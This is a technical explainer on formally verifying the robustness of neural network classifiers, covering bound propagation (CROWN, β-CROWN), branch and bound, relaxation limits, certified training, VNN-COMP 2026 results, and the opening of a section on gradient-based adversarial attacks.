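Solving linear programs takes a long time on a large network. CROWN, a method from 2018, obtains a bound by substitution alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it as working backwards from the output. CROWN places one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below. If h has a negative coefficient in the margin, CROWN substitutes the upper line, because a larger h makes the margin smaller. If the coefficient is positive, it substitutes the lower line. For the example:

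1 − h1 − h2
≥ 1 − (z1 + 2ε)/2 − (z2 + 2ε)/2
= 1 − 2ε − x1
≥ 1 − 3ε

Here the result equals that of the linear program. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

The last step is to minimise a linear function a·x + c over the ball. For the L_p ball of radius ε around x0, the minimum is

a·x0 + c − ε·‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

This formula covers the L_2 ball as easily as the L_∞ ball, but a solver restricted to linear arithmetic cannot express the L_2 ball exactly. In the example, z1 and z2 range only from −1.41ε to 1.41ε over the L_2 ball, so the bound becomes 1 − 2.41ε. This proves robustness for ε up to about 0.41.

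CROWN's lower line is h ≥ αz, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN chooses the slopes by a fixed rule, while a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The slopes make no difference in the example, because both ReLUs only lower the margin. They would matter for a lower bound on h1 + h2 − x1, whose smallest value is 0. At ε = 0.4, setting both slopes to 0 leaves −x1 and setting both to 1 leaves x1, either of which can be as low as −0.4. With both slopes at 0.5, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact.

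### The branch-and-bound tree of the example

When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier starts to split. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban give branch and bound as a short loop. The verifier takes an unresolved case, looks for a counterexample, and computes a bound. If the bound is zero or less, it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. At ε = 0.4 the two-ReLU example needs two splits:

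| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| no split | −0.2 | split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | 0.2 | closed |
| h1 active | −0.2 | split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 0.2 | closed |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 0.2 | closed |

With h1 inactive, the margin is 1 − h2, and since h2 is at most 0.8, interval bounds are enough to close the branch. With h1 active, h1 equals z1 and only the second ReLU still needs a relaxation:

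1 − z1 − (z2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2

This falls to −0.2 at (0.4, 0.4). At that point the second ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.4. Splitting on h2 removes the error. The margin is 1 − 2·x1 if h2 is active and 1 − x1 − x2 if it is inactive, and both are at least 0.2.

The finished tree has three leaves, one fewer than the number of activation patterns. At radius ε, the bound at every leaf is 1 − 2ε, so the same tree proves local robustness for every ε below 0.5.

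At ε = 0.6 the verifier needs no split. The first bound is −0.8, and the linear function that gives this bound reaches its minimum wherever x1 = 0.6. The verifier runs the network on such a point, such as (0.6, 0), gets a score of 1.2 for class B, and returns the point as an adversarial example.

In a large network, it matters a great deal which ReLU the verifier splits first, although it makes no difference in the example because the two ReLUs are mirror images. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the ReLU with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching computes the bounds for the best few candidates before choosing. On one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues cut the average time per query from 226 to 118 seconds by switching from BaBSR to filtered smart branching.

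### Using the split constraints

Each split adds a condition, such as z1 ≥ 0. Plain CROWN replaces the split ReLU with the correct straight line but still minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that violate the condition. This caused no problem in the tree above, but it does if we add a third ReLU with input z3 = −x1 − 0.1. When the first two ReLUs are active, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, so x1 cannot be negative, z3 is at most −0.1, and the third ReLU is always inactive. But at ε = 0.4, plain CROWN still allows x1 = −0.4, which gives z3 = 0.3, so it treats the third ReLU as unstable.

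β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies each split condition by a non-negative number β and adds it to the bound. In this branch z1 and z2 are non-negative, so adding half of each to z3 can only increase it:

z3 ≤ z3 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 = −0.1

The method finds good values of β by gradient ascent, together with the slopes α.

The same multipliers expose empty branches. Suppose the verifier assumes that all three ReLUs are active, which no input allows. For any b ≥ 0,

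margin ≥ margin − b·z1 − b·z2 − 2b·z3 = margin + 0.2·b

would have to hold throughout the branch. As b grows, the lower bound rises without limit, which is possible only if the branch contains no input. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is not complete and needs occasional help from a linear programming solver. Wang and colleagues prove that with β it is complete.

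They also prove that, with the best α and β, the method reaches the same bound as the linear program with triangles and split conditions, provided both use the same limits l and u for the hidden neurons. The method can reach a tighter bound if it also tightens those limits during the optimisation, whereas the linear program has to fix them in advance.

### Why GPUs suit bound propagation

Simplex moves from one candidate solution to the next in steps called pivots, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Two subproblems usually need different sequences of pivots, so processing them together on a graphics processor (GPU) saves little time, because a GPU is fastest when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Bound propagation, by contrast, performs the same matrix multiplications for every subproblem, so a verifier can stack thousands of subproblems into one batch.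 It can also compute the gradients for α and β with ordinary deep-learning software.

Gradient ascent can also stop at any time, because every permitted α and β gives a valid bound. If the basic simplex method stops early while minimising the margin, its current value may be above the minimum of the relaxed problem, in which case it is not a valid lower bound.

Wang and colleagues' results on one CIFAR-10 network show how much this matters. Both verifiers below used the BaBSR splitting rule on the same 100 queries, with a limit of one hour each.

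| Bounding method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |

β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches in a tenth of the time. The comparison does not separate the algorithm from the hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors and Wang and colleagues took its figures from earlier work.

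### The convex relaxation barrier

Tighter single-neuron relaxations could avoid some splits, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that there is a limit to how tight they can be. Given only the bounds l and u on a ReLU's input, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all the possible values. No method in this family can therefore do better than the linear program that uses triangles and the tightest l and u that such programs can provide. The paper proves that the same limit applies to methods based on the dual problem, which approach the minimum from below through multipliers.

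They then computed that optimum on a cluster of 1,000 machines, solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Each figure is a bound on the robust error, the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the surrounding L_∞ ball.

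| Training | ε | Lower bound from an attack | Range from a mixed-integer solver | Upper bound from the best triangle program | Upper bound from a fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the mixed-integer solver certified enough images to lower the upper bound to 34.4%, while the best triangle program could not get below 61.6%. The relaxation alone accounts for at least those 27 points. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown because the mixed-integer solver ran out of time on many images.

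The two-ReLU example has the same limit. Its values of l and u are already exact, but the triangle relaxation proves robustness only up to a radius of 1/3, and the true radius is 1.5 times that. On ten MNIST images, Salman and colleagues found that the radii proved for networks without certified training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances at which an attack succeeded.

### Ways past the barrier

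Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxation with branch and bound, which β-CROWN later did on a large scale. Tighter relaxations are also possible if they use more than l and u. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one ReLU at a time but takes into account the limits on each of the neuron's inputs, as well as those on their weighted sum. In the example this gives

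h1 ≤ x2 + ε and h2 ≤ ε − x2

The first inequality holds because h1 is either 0 or x1 + x2, and x1 is at most ε. The second follows similarly. Together they limit h1 + h2 to 2ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 2ε, which is exact. Larger networks can have very many such inequalities, and a verifier has to choose which ones to use.

Multi-neuron relaxations, such as the joint bounds that Shmuel and Katz added to Marabou, can reach the same limit of 2ε in the example.

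On real networks, joint constraints certified many more images than single-neuron bounds, and branching certified more still. Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 images with a small convolutional MNIST network. CROWN-style bounds certified 15.8% of the images, and PRIMA, the strongest multi-neuron method they tested, certified 59.8%. β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 72.7%. No method could have certified more than 73.2%, because an attack succeeded on the other images. β-CROWN took 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA. Semidefinite relaxations, which add certain quadratic constraints, also lie outside Salman and colleagues' framework. One such method needed two to three hours on a GPU to compare the correct class with a single other class.

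*Expressivity* results explain part of this pattern. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) asks which functions some ReLU network can compute in such a way that the relaxation gives exact bounds. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, such a network exists. For the maximum of two inputs, no finite network makes the triangle relaxation exact. The usual encoding is

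max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows max(a, b) to be 1.5 at a = b = 1, where its true value is 1. The theorem implies that no rewriting of the network can remove this kind of error for every range of inputs.

Multi-neuron relaxations can represent more, but according to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), they remain incomplete for general ReLU networks even if they capture all the neurons in each layer as tightly as possible. For example, suppose the first layer computes p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. At most one of them can be positive, but the smallest convex set containing all the possible pairs also includes (0.5, 0.5). If the next layer computes |p − 0.5| + |q − 0.5|, which takes four ReLUs, the true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation allows 0.

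The paper also proves that layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxations become complete if the verifier can first rewrite the network without changing the function it computes. No single-neuron relaxation has this property. Multi-neuron relaxations also need fewer pieces when the verifier partitions the problem to reach an exact answer. These results show what is possible in principle, but they do not guarantee that rewriting the network or computing joint bounds takes less time than branching.

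### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods in α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on the bounds described above. GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use general linear constraints, which it handles with multipliers like β. BICCOS derives cuts from branches the search has already closed.

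The two-ReLU example shows how much one cut can achieve. Let a1 and a2 be the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding, each 1 if its ReLU is active. At ε = 0.4, the leaf with both ReLUs active contains no adversarial example, so the verifier can add

a1 + a2 ≤ 1

The encoding already requires h1 ≤ 0.8·a1 and h2 ≤ 0.8·a2. With the cut, h1 + h2 is at most 0.8 even when a1 and a2 can take fractional values. Class B would need a score of 1, so the ball contains no adversarial example. Closing one leaf therefore settles the other two. In a large network, the same kind of cut can tighten bounds in distant parts of the tree.

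### Branch and bound as an SMT search

This cut forbids the same combination of states as ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2, the conflict clause the solver learned in the DPLL(T) run on the same example. That run also checked the same three cases as the branch-and-bound tree. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2018) describes SMT-based verifiers such as Reluplex as forms of branch and bound. Choosing a ReLU's state is branching, and the theory solver's check is a form of bounding.

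A typical SMT solver follows one branch at a time and records why each one fails, while a typical branch-and-bound verifier processes a large batch of open branches and, in its basic form, records nothing from the branches it closes. If stopped early, branch and bound can report the lowest bound among its leaves as a valid bound on the margin, while an SMT solver has only the clauses it has learned so far.

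These differences have narrowed. The SMT-based tools NeuralSAT and Marabou both use relaxations to close branches (Marabou's DeepPoly is closely related to CROWN), and BICCOS gives α,β-CROWN a counterpart to conflict learning. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth, both on machines with GPUs. The ranking does not isolate the effect of any one component, but the algorithms support treating branch and bound as the same search with a much stronger theory solver.

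### Training networks for verification

Certified training makes the network easier to bound. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. Robust training aims to minimise the highest loss anywhere in the ball. Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training needs an approximation. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which may be lower than the maximum. Certified training computes the loss from lower bounds on the margins, which gives a value that is never below the maximum but often above it.

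The first widely used version takes its bounds from IBP. Training starts with the ordinary loss and a tiny ball, then gradually enlarges the ball and gives the certified loss more weight. The loosest bounds work well here because the network adapts to them during training. Suppose training removed x2 from the two-ReLU example, so both ReLUs computed max(0, x1). Class B would still score at most 2ε in the ball, and the robustness radius would still be 0.5. Interval bounds would now give 1 − 2ε, so the radius they prove would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

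However, the simplified network is less flexible. It assigns (0, 2) to class A, whereas the original assigns it to class B. If inputs like (0, 2) really belong to B, this change lowers ordinary accuracy.

Later methods try to reduce this cost. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, compares four of the main ones:

- IBP uses interval bounds throughout.
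- CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final margin.
- SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around a point found by an attack.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average, w·(certified loss) + (1 − w)·(loss under attack).

SABR's smaller box gives a more realistic loss. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.4, interval bounds over the whole ball give a margin of −0.6, although the true minimum is 0.2. Over a box of half-width 0.04 around (0.36, 0), they give 0.12. This bound holds only within the smaller box, so it does not prove robustness over the whole ball. The loss in MTL-IBP is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss either. Training does not need these guarantees because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

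Kaulen and colleagues retuned all four methods on CIFAR-10. For each method, the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, for one earlier published result and a comparable retuned network.

| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
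| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

At a radius of 8/255, even the best of these networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, compared with about 5% for the non-robust network that Salvatore and colleagues examined.

Kaulen and colleagues' main criticism is that researchers usually report a single setting for each method. Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of two single settings may only reflect the trade-off each team chose. They instead ran 300 trials per method and benchmark and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which no other trial produced a network at least as good on both measures and better on one. Careful tuning improved older methods a great deal, and CROWN-IBP gained more than five points on both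 measures at 2/255. At 8/255, newer methods had hardly any advantage over plain IBP.

A second criticism is that researchers commonly tune these methods on the same test images they use to report results, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison, so the retuned figures above are inflated as well. When they tuned on separate validation images, every front at 2/255 was strictly worse.

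They also found that cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. They therefore recommend training networks that fast verification can handle, instead of extending time limits to certify a few more images.

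## What verifiers can prove in 2026

The broadest public record of what verifiers can prove comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP, whose organisers run every tool on the same queries. Ladner and colleagues report that 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track (94%).

That rate is a poor guide to image classifiers. Almost a third of the queries are about two tiny networks with 128 ReLUs each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Of the 209 queries it did not solve, 200 were about image classifiers.

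### Rules, hardware and time limits

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits for one benchmark are supposed to total no more than six hours. A benchmark with many queries therefore has little time for each. The 200 CIFAR-100 queries get 100 seconds each, while the 18 queries about VGG-16, a much larger network, get 20 minutes on average.

Teams choose one of three rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and one GPU each. The top eight tools all used the machine with an A10G GPU, which has 24 GB of memory.

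The organisers award points per query as described earlier, then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries thus counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for finishing before the time limit. In the main track, where the maximum score was 2,400, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, the newcomer vibecheck 2,278.6, PyRAT 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT, the entrant built on DPLL(T), 1,725.5.

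A year earlier, NeuralSAT had come second of seven (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so NeuralSAT's drop to fourth probably reflects stronger rivals, new benchmarks and penalties for wrong answers.

### Results on selected benchmarks

In the table, "solved" includes both SAT and UNSAT verdicts, and the number in brackets counts only the UNSAT verdicts, which are the proofs. All the benchmarks are from the main track.

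| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted change | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 | 100% (139) | 98.4% (139) |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small change to an image | 200 | 80.0% (127) | 68.5% (104) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small change to an image | 200 | 88.5% (139) | 68.0% (100) |
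| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | L_∞, 1/255 | 200 | 61.5% (123) | 31.5% (63) |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | L_∞, radius 1 to 15 | 45 | 80.0% (0) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 100% (18) | 83.3% (15) |

For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Ladner and colleagues do not restate the radius and refer readers to the 2022 competition.

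The best tools now tie on ACAS Xu, the benchmark on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The original runs on the same networks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now completes many of the proofs in about two seconds, though better hardware accounts for part of the gain.

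No tool proved robustness for any query on the traffic-sign networks. The benchmark tests three images on each of three binarised networks, at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in steps of the 8-bit scale. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 queries, so proofs are lacking mostly because the networks are not robust at these radii. The other nine queries remain unresolved. Jia and Rinard's much better results came from binarised networks that they had trained to be easy to verify.

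The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, much as the proof that verification is hard does. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100. This is consistent with the proof, because the formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver.

Relusplitter rewrites networks to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing any scores. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 queries on the original and rewritten networks, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94. Queries on the rewritten networks had three times the time limit of those on the originals.

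### How the choice of queries shapes the rates

Benchmark authors often remove easy queries, which can change a solve rate more than the choice of verifier does. Suppose a benchmark consists of the two-ReLU example with queries at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. CROWN proves the first three without splitting, and an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.6, so a tool that combines the two solves four of the five. If the author drops every query that CROWN can prove or an attack can refute, only ε = 0.4 remains, and the same tool solves none.

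The α,β-CROWN team created the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. It removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove but kept some with known adversarial examples (about 18% for CIFAR-100). The transformer benchmark excludes both easily proved queries and those with known adversarial examples.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows the effect. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without ever splitting the query into subproblems. If none of these settles the query, it stops without an answer.

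| Benchmark | Queries | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 |

Branch and bound adds almost nothing on the malware classifiers. On CIFAR-100 it accounts for every proof, but mainly because the filter had already removed the queries that needed no branching. α,β-CROWN's 80% is therefore its rate on hard queries, and would probably be higher on a random sample of test images. α,β-CROWN also had a slight hardware advantage, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

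The CORA row shows another way a rate can mislead. α,β-CROWN solved 84.4% of the 180 queries, but only 25 of its results were proofs, and the other 127 were adversarial examples.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

A third benchmark allows a direct comparison of the filtered and unfiltered rates. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes a certified loss with a loss under attack. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

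| Data set and L_∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
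| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier settled 95% of the queries and left 2,994 undecided. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of the 60,000 queries according to how long they had taken: 12 took less than 10 seconds, 12 took 10 to 100 seconds, 18 took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and 18 had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% of these and NeuralSAT 33.3%. α,β-CROWN therefore scored 95% or 63% on the same networks, depending on which images were tested.

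The undecided queries also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.04% against 60.28%, but any of the undecided images might be robust too. The true share of images that each network classifies correctly throughout the ball is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

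Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of little use if nobody can show that it is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. Hardly any queries time out at 8/255, however, even though the ball is four times as wide. Training for the larger radius makes a network easier to bound, and the network's much lower ordinary accuracy leaves fewer correctly classified images to verify.

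### Why the VGG-16 result is narrower than it looks

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, far more than any other network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all of the network's 18 properties, but these proofs do not show that verifiers can now handle ImageNet classifiers at the usual L_∞ radius of 4/255.

Each query permits changes to randomly chosen pixels, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues give neither the radii nor the number of pixels in each query. When only a few pixels can change, most of the network stays fixed. Each of the roughly 3.2 million ReLUs in VGG-16's first layer receives a patch of three by three pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them, or about 0.02%. The change spreads through later layers, but the input region still has only three dimensions, one for each colour value of the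 pixel.

The standard VGG-16 weights come from ordinary training, and networks trained that way usually have an adversarial example within 4/255 of almost every image when every pixel can change. If the benchmark uses those weights, as seems likely, local robustness at 4/255 is false for most images, and no sound verifier could prove it. That would be another reason the proofs for whole images must use a much smaller radius.

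The benchmark shows that bound propagation can run on a network of this size, and that its bounds remain tight enough to be useful when the input region is small.

### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer leaves a linear problem.

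A verifier can easily bound a product too loosely. If a and b both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the product a·b is x² and cannot be negative. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges of a and b gets a lower bound of −1. α,β-CROWN handles such operations by splitting the range of a neuron's input into smaller intervals, which tightens the bounds on each one.

The α,β-CROWN team built its transformer benchmark with these difficulties in mind. One network has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads per layer, and both use batch normalisation instead of the layer normalisation usual in transformers. They have at most 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of the 86 million in ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries, vibecheck 111,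 PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned UNSAT on all 200 queries, which is the most striking result of the competition if the answers are correct. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because, before choosing the queries, they removed every image for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. No competitor found an adversarial example in the benchmark either, so a program that answered UNSAT without examining the network would also have scored 200 out of 200.

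ACT's other results don't independently support its transformer proofs. It solved 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, where α,β-CROWN solved 160, and it received ten penalties for wrong answers on other benchmarks. All 200 transformer properties may well be true, so these results don't show that ACT's proofs are wrong. Until someone checks those proofs, the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer measure of what verifiers can prove about these networks.

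### Variation between training runs

Competition results come from particular trained networks, and another training run might have produced quite different results. Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers from the first section differed only in their random seed. Le and Cao also measured the share of images proved robust at other radii and on a second data set, where networks recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. Each row below covers ten networks and 100 images per network.

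| Data set | L_∞ radius | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

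The steep fall in the average partly explains the differences on the digits. It drops by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, so most images seem to stop being provable in that range. A network whose provable radii are all 10% smaller than another's would then lose a large share of its images at once. The differences come from the networks rather than the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966.

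For the Mars images, the correlation was much weaker, as low as 0.311 at a radius of 0.0006, so the network that scored best on one set of images would not reliably be the best on another. A weak correlation is not very surprising, though, given 50 images in each half and small differences between the networks.

Le and Cao compare these standard deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from about 2 to 10 percentage points. None of the 11 reports a confidence interval. The comparison is a good argument for reporting one, but it does not show that the improvements are due to chance. Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss, which does not control the bounds, while many methods train for certification directly. Their results, from only ten small networks per data set, do not show whether networks from certified training vary as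 much between runs.

### Memory and several GPUs

GPU memory also limits the size of the networks that verifiers can handle. One possible remedy is to spread the network over several GPUs, as developers do when they train large models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of doing this with the software underlying α,β-CROWN, each on two GPUs.

In the first, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and does half of the calculation. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per GPU. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, their version uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons, and the errors grow quickly with depth. On a digit classifier with two pairs of split layers, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6. With three pairs they moved by almost 800, so they were still valid but useless for a proof.

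The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits the weights across GPUs only for storage. Each GPU collects a layer's whole weight matrix just before using it and discards it afterwards. Every calculation is the same as on a single GPU, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks.

Splitting the weights between two GPUs no longer saved memory once branch and bound began, because α-CROWN keeps a separate slope for each ReLU in every subproblem of the batch, and these slopes take up far more memory than the weights. One digit classifier had 1.5 MB of weights and about 1.5 GB of slopes, and the split slightly increased the memory each GPU needed. The same happened with the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition, which had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. α,β-CROWN proved the property tested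 on that network with either one GPU or two.

VGG-16's 138 million parameters take up about 0.55 GB when stored as 32-bit numbers, which easily fits on the competition's 24 GB GPU. The network also has about 13.6 million ReLUs. If all of them were unstable, one slope for each would add 54 MB per subproblem, so a batch of 500 subproblems would need 27 GB for the slopes alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes between GPUs next. Nobody has yet shown how much that would help, and their own tests used at most two GPUs.

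### Text classifiers and language models

Almost a third of the competition's queries concern two tiny networks that classify text. They belong to the safeNLP benchmark, whose two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network that the verifier checks receives only 30 of them. That network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs.

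The benchmark defines the permitted changes by altering each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as introducing typing errors or rewording it with another language model. It then converts all the versions to numbers and takes the smallest box that contains them. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries within 20 seconds each and proved 418 of the boxes safe.

These proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs. They do not apply to a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. Ladner and colleagues also list *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which NeuralSAT's developers work towards a method of bounding large GPT models, but the safeNLP results are not evidence about such models.

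### A verifier written by an AI system

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University developed vibecheck, which came second in both tracks. Over two months, they had Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, write the code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. vibecheck solved 3,108 queries in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty for a wrong answer.

Most of vibecheck's components are familiar: bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes as in α-CROWN, and two other ways of enclosing the network's possible outputs. Its developers describe the GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". They were well placed to direct the work because Bak had already written nnenum, another verifier in the competition, and many of the benchmarks had been public for years. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly experts can now build a competitive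 verifier than of new ways to verify. In the main track, vibecheck fell furthest behind α,β-CROWN on the traffic-sign networks, where it found adversarial examples for 22 queries and α,β-CROWN found them for 36. Its largest shortfall in proofs was 12, on the transformers.

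## Finding adversarial examples by attack

An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example but cannot prove that none exists. Most attacks follow the gradient, the list of derivatives of a score or loss with respect to each input value. One step takes a small multiple of the time needed to classify an image, so attacks can run on networks far too large for an exact proof. But they can miss adversarial examples, even in a network as small as the two-ReLU example.

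### Gradient steps

The attack tries to raise the training loss at x′, written L(x′, y). One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient of this loss. Training uses the gradient to change the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)))

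The sign function turns each derivative into −1, 0 or 1, and clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the loss were linear, this step would reach the worst point in the L_∞ ball. But a ReLU network is linear only within each piece, and a step of size ε may cross into pieces where the gradient is different.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each one:

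x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η·sign(∇L(x_k, y)))

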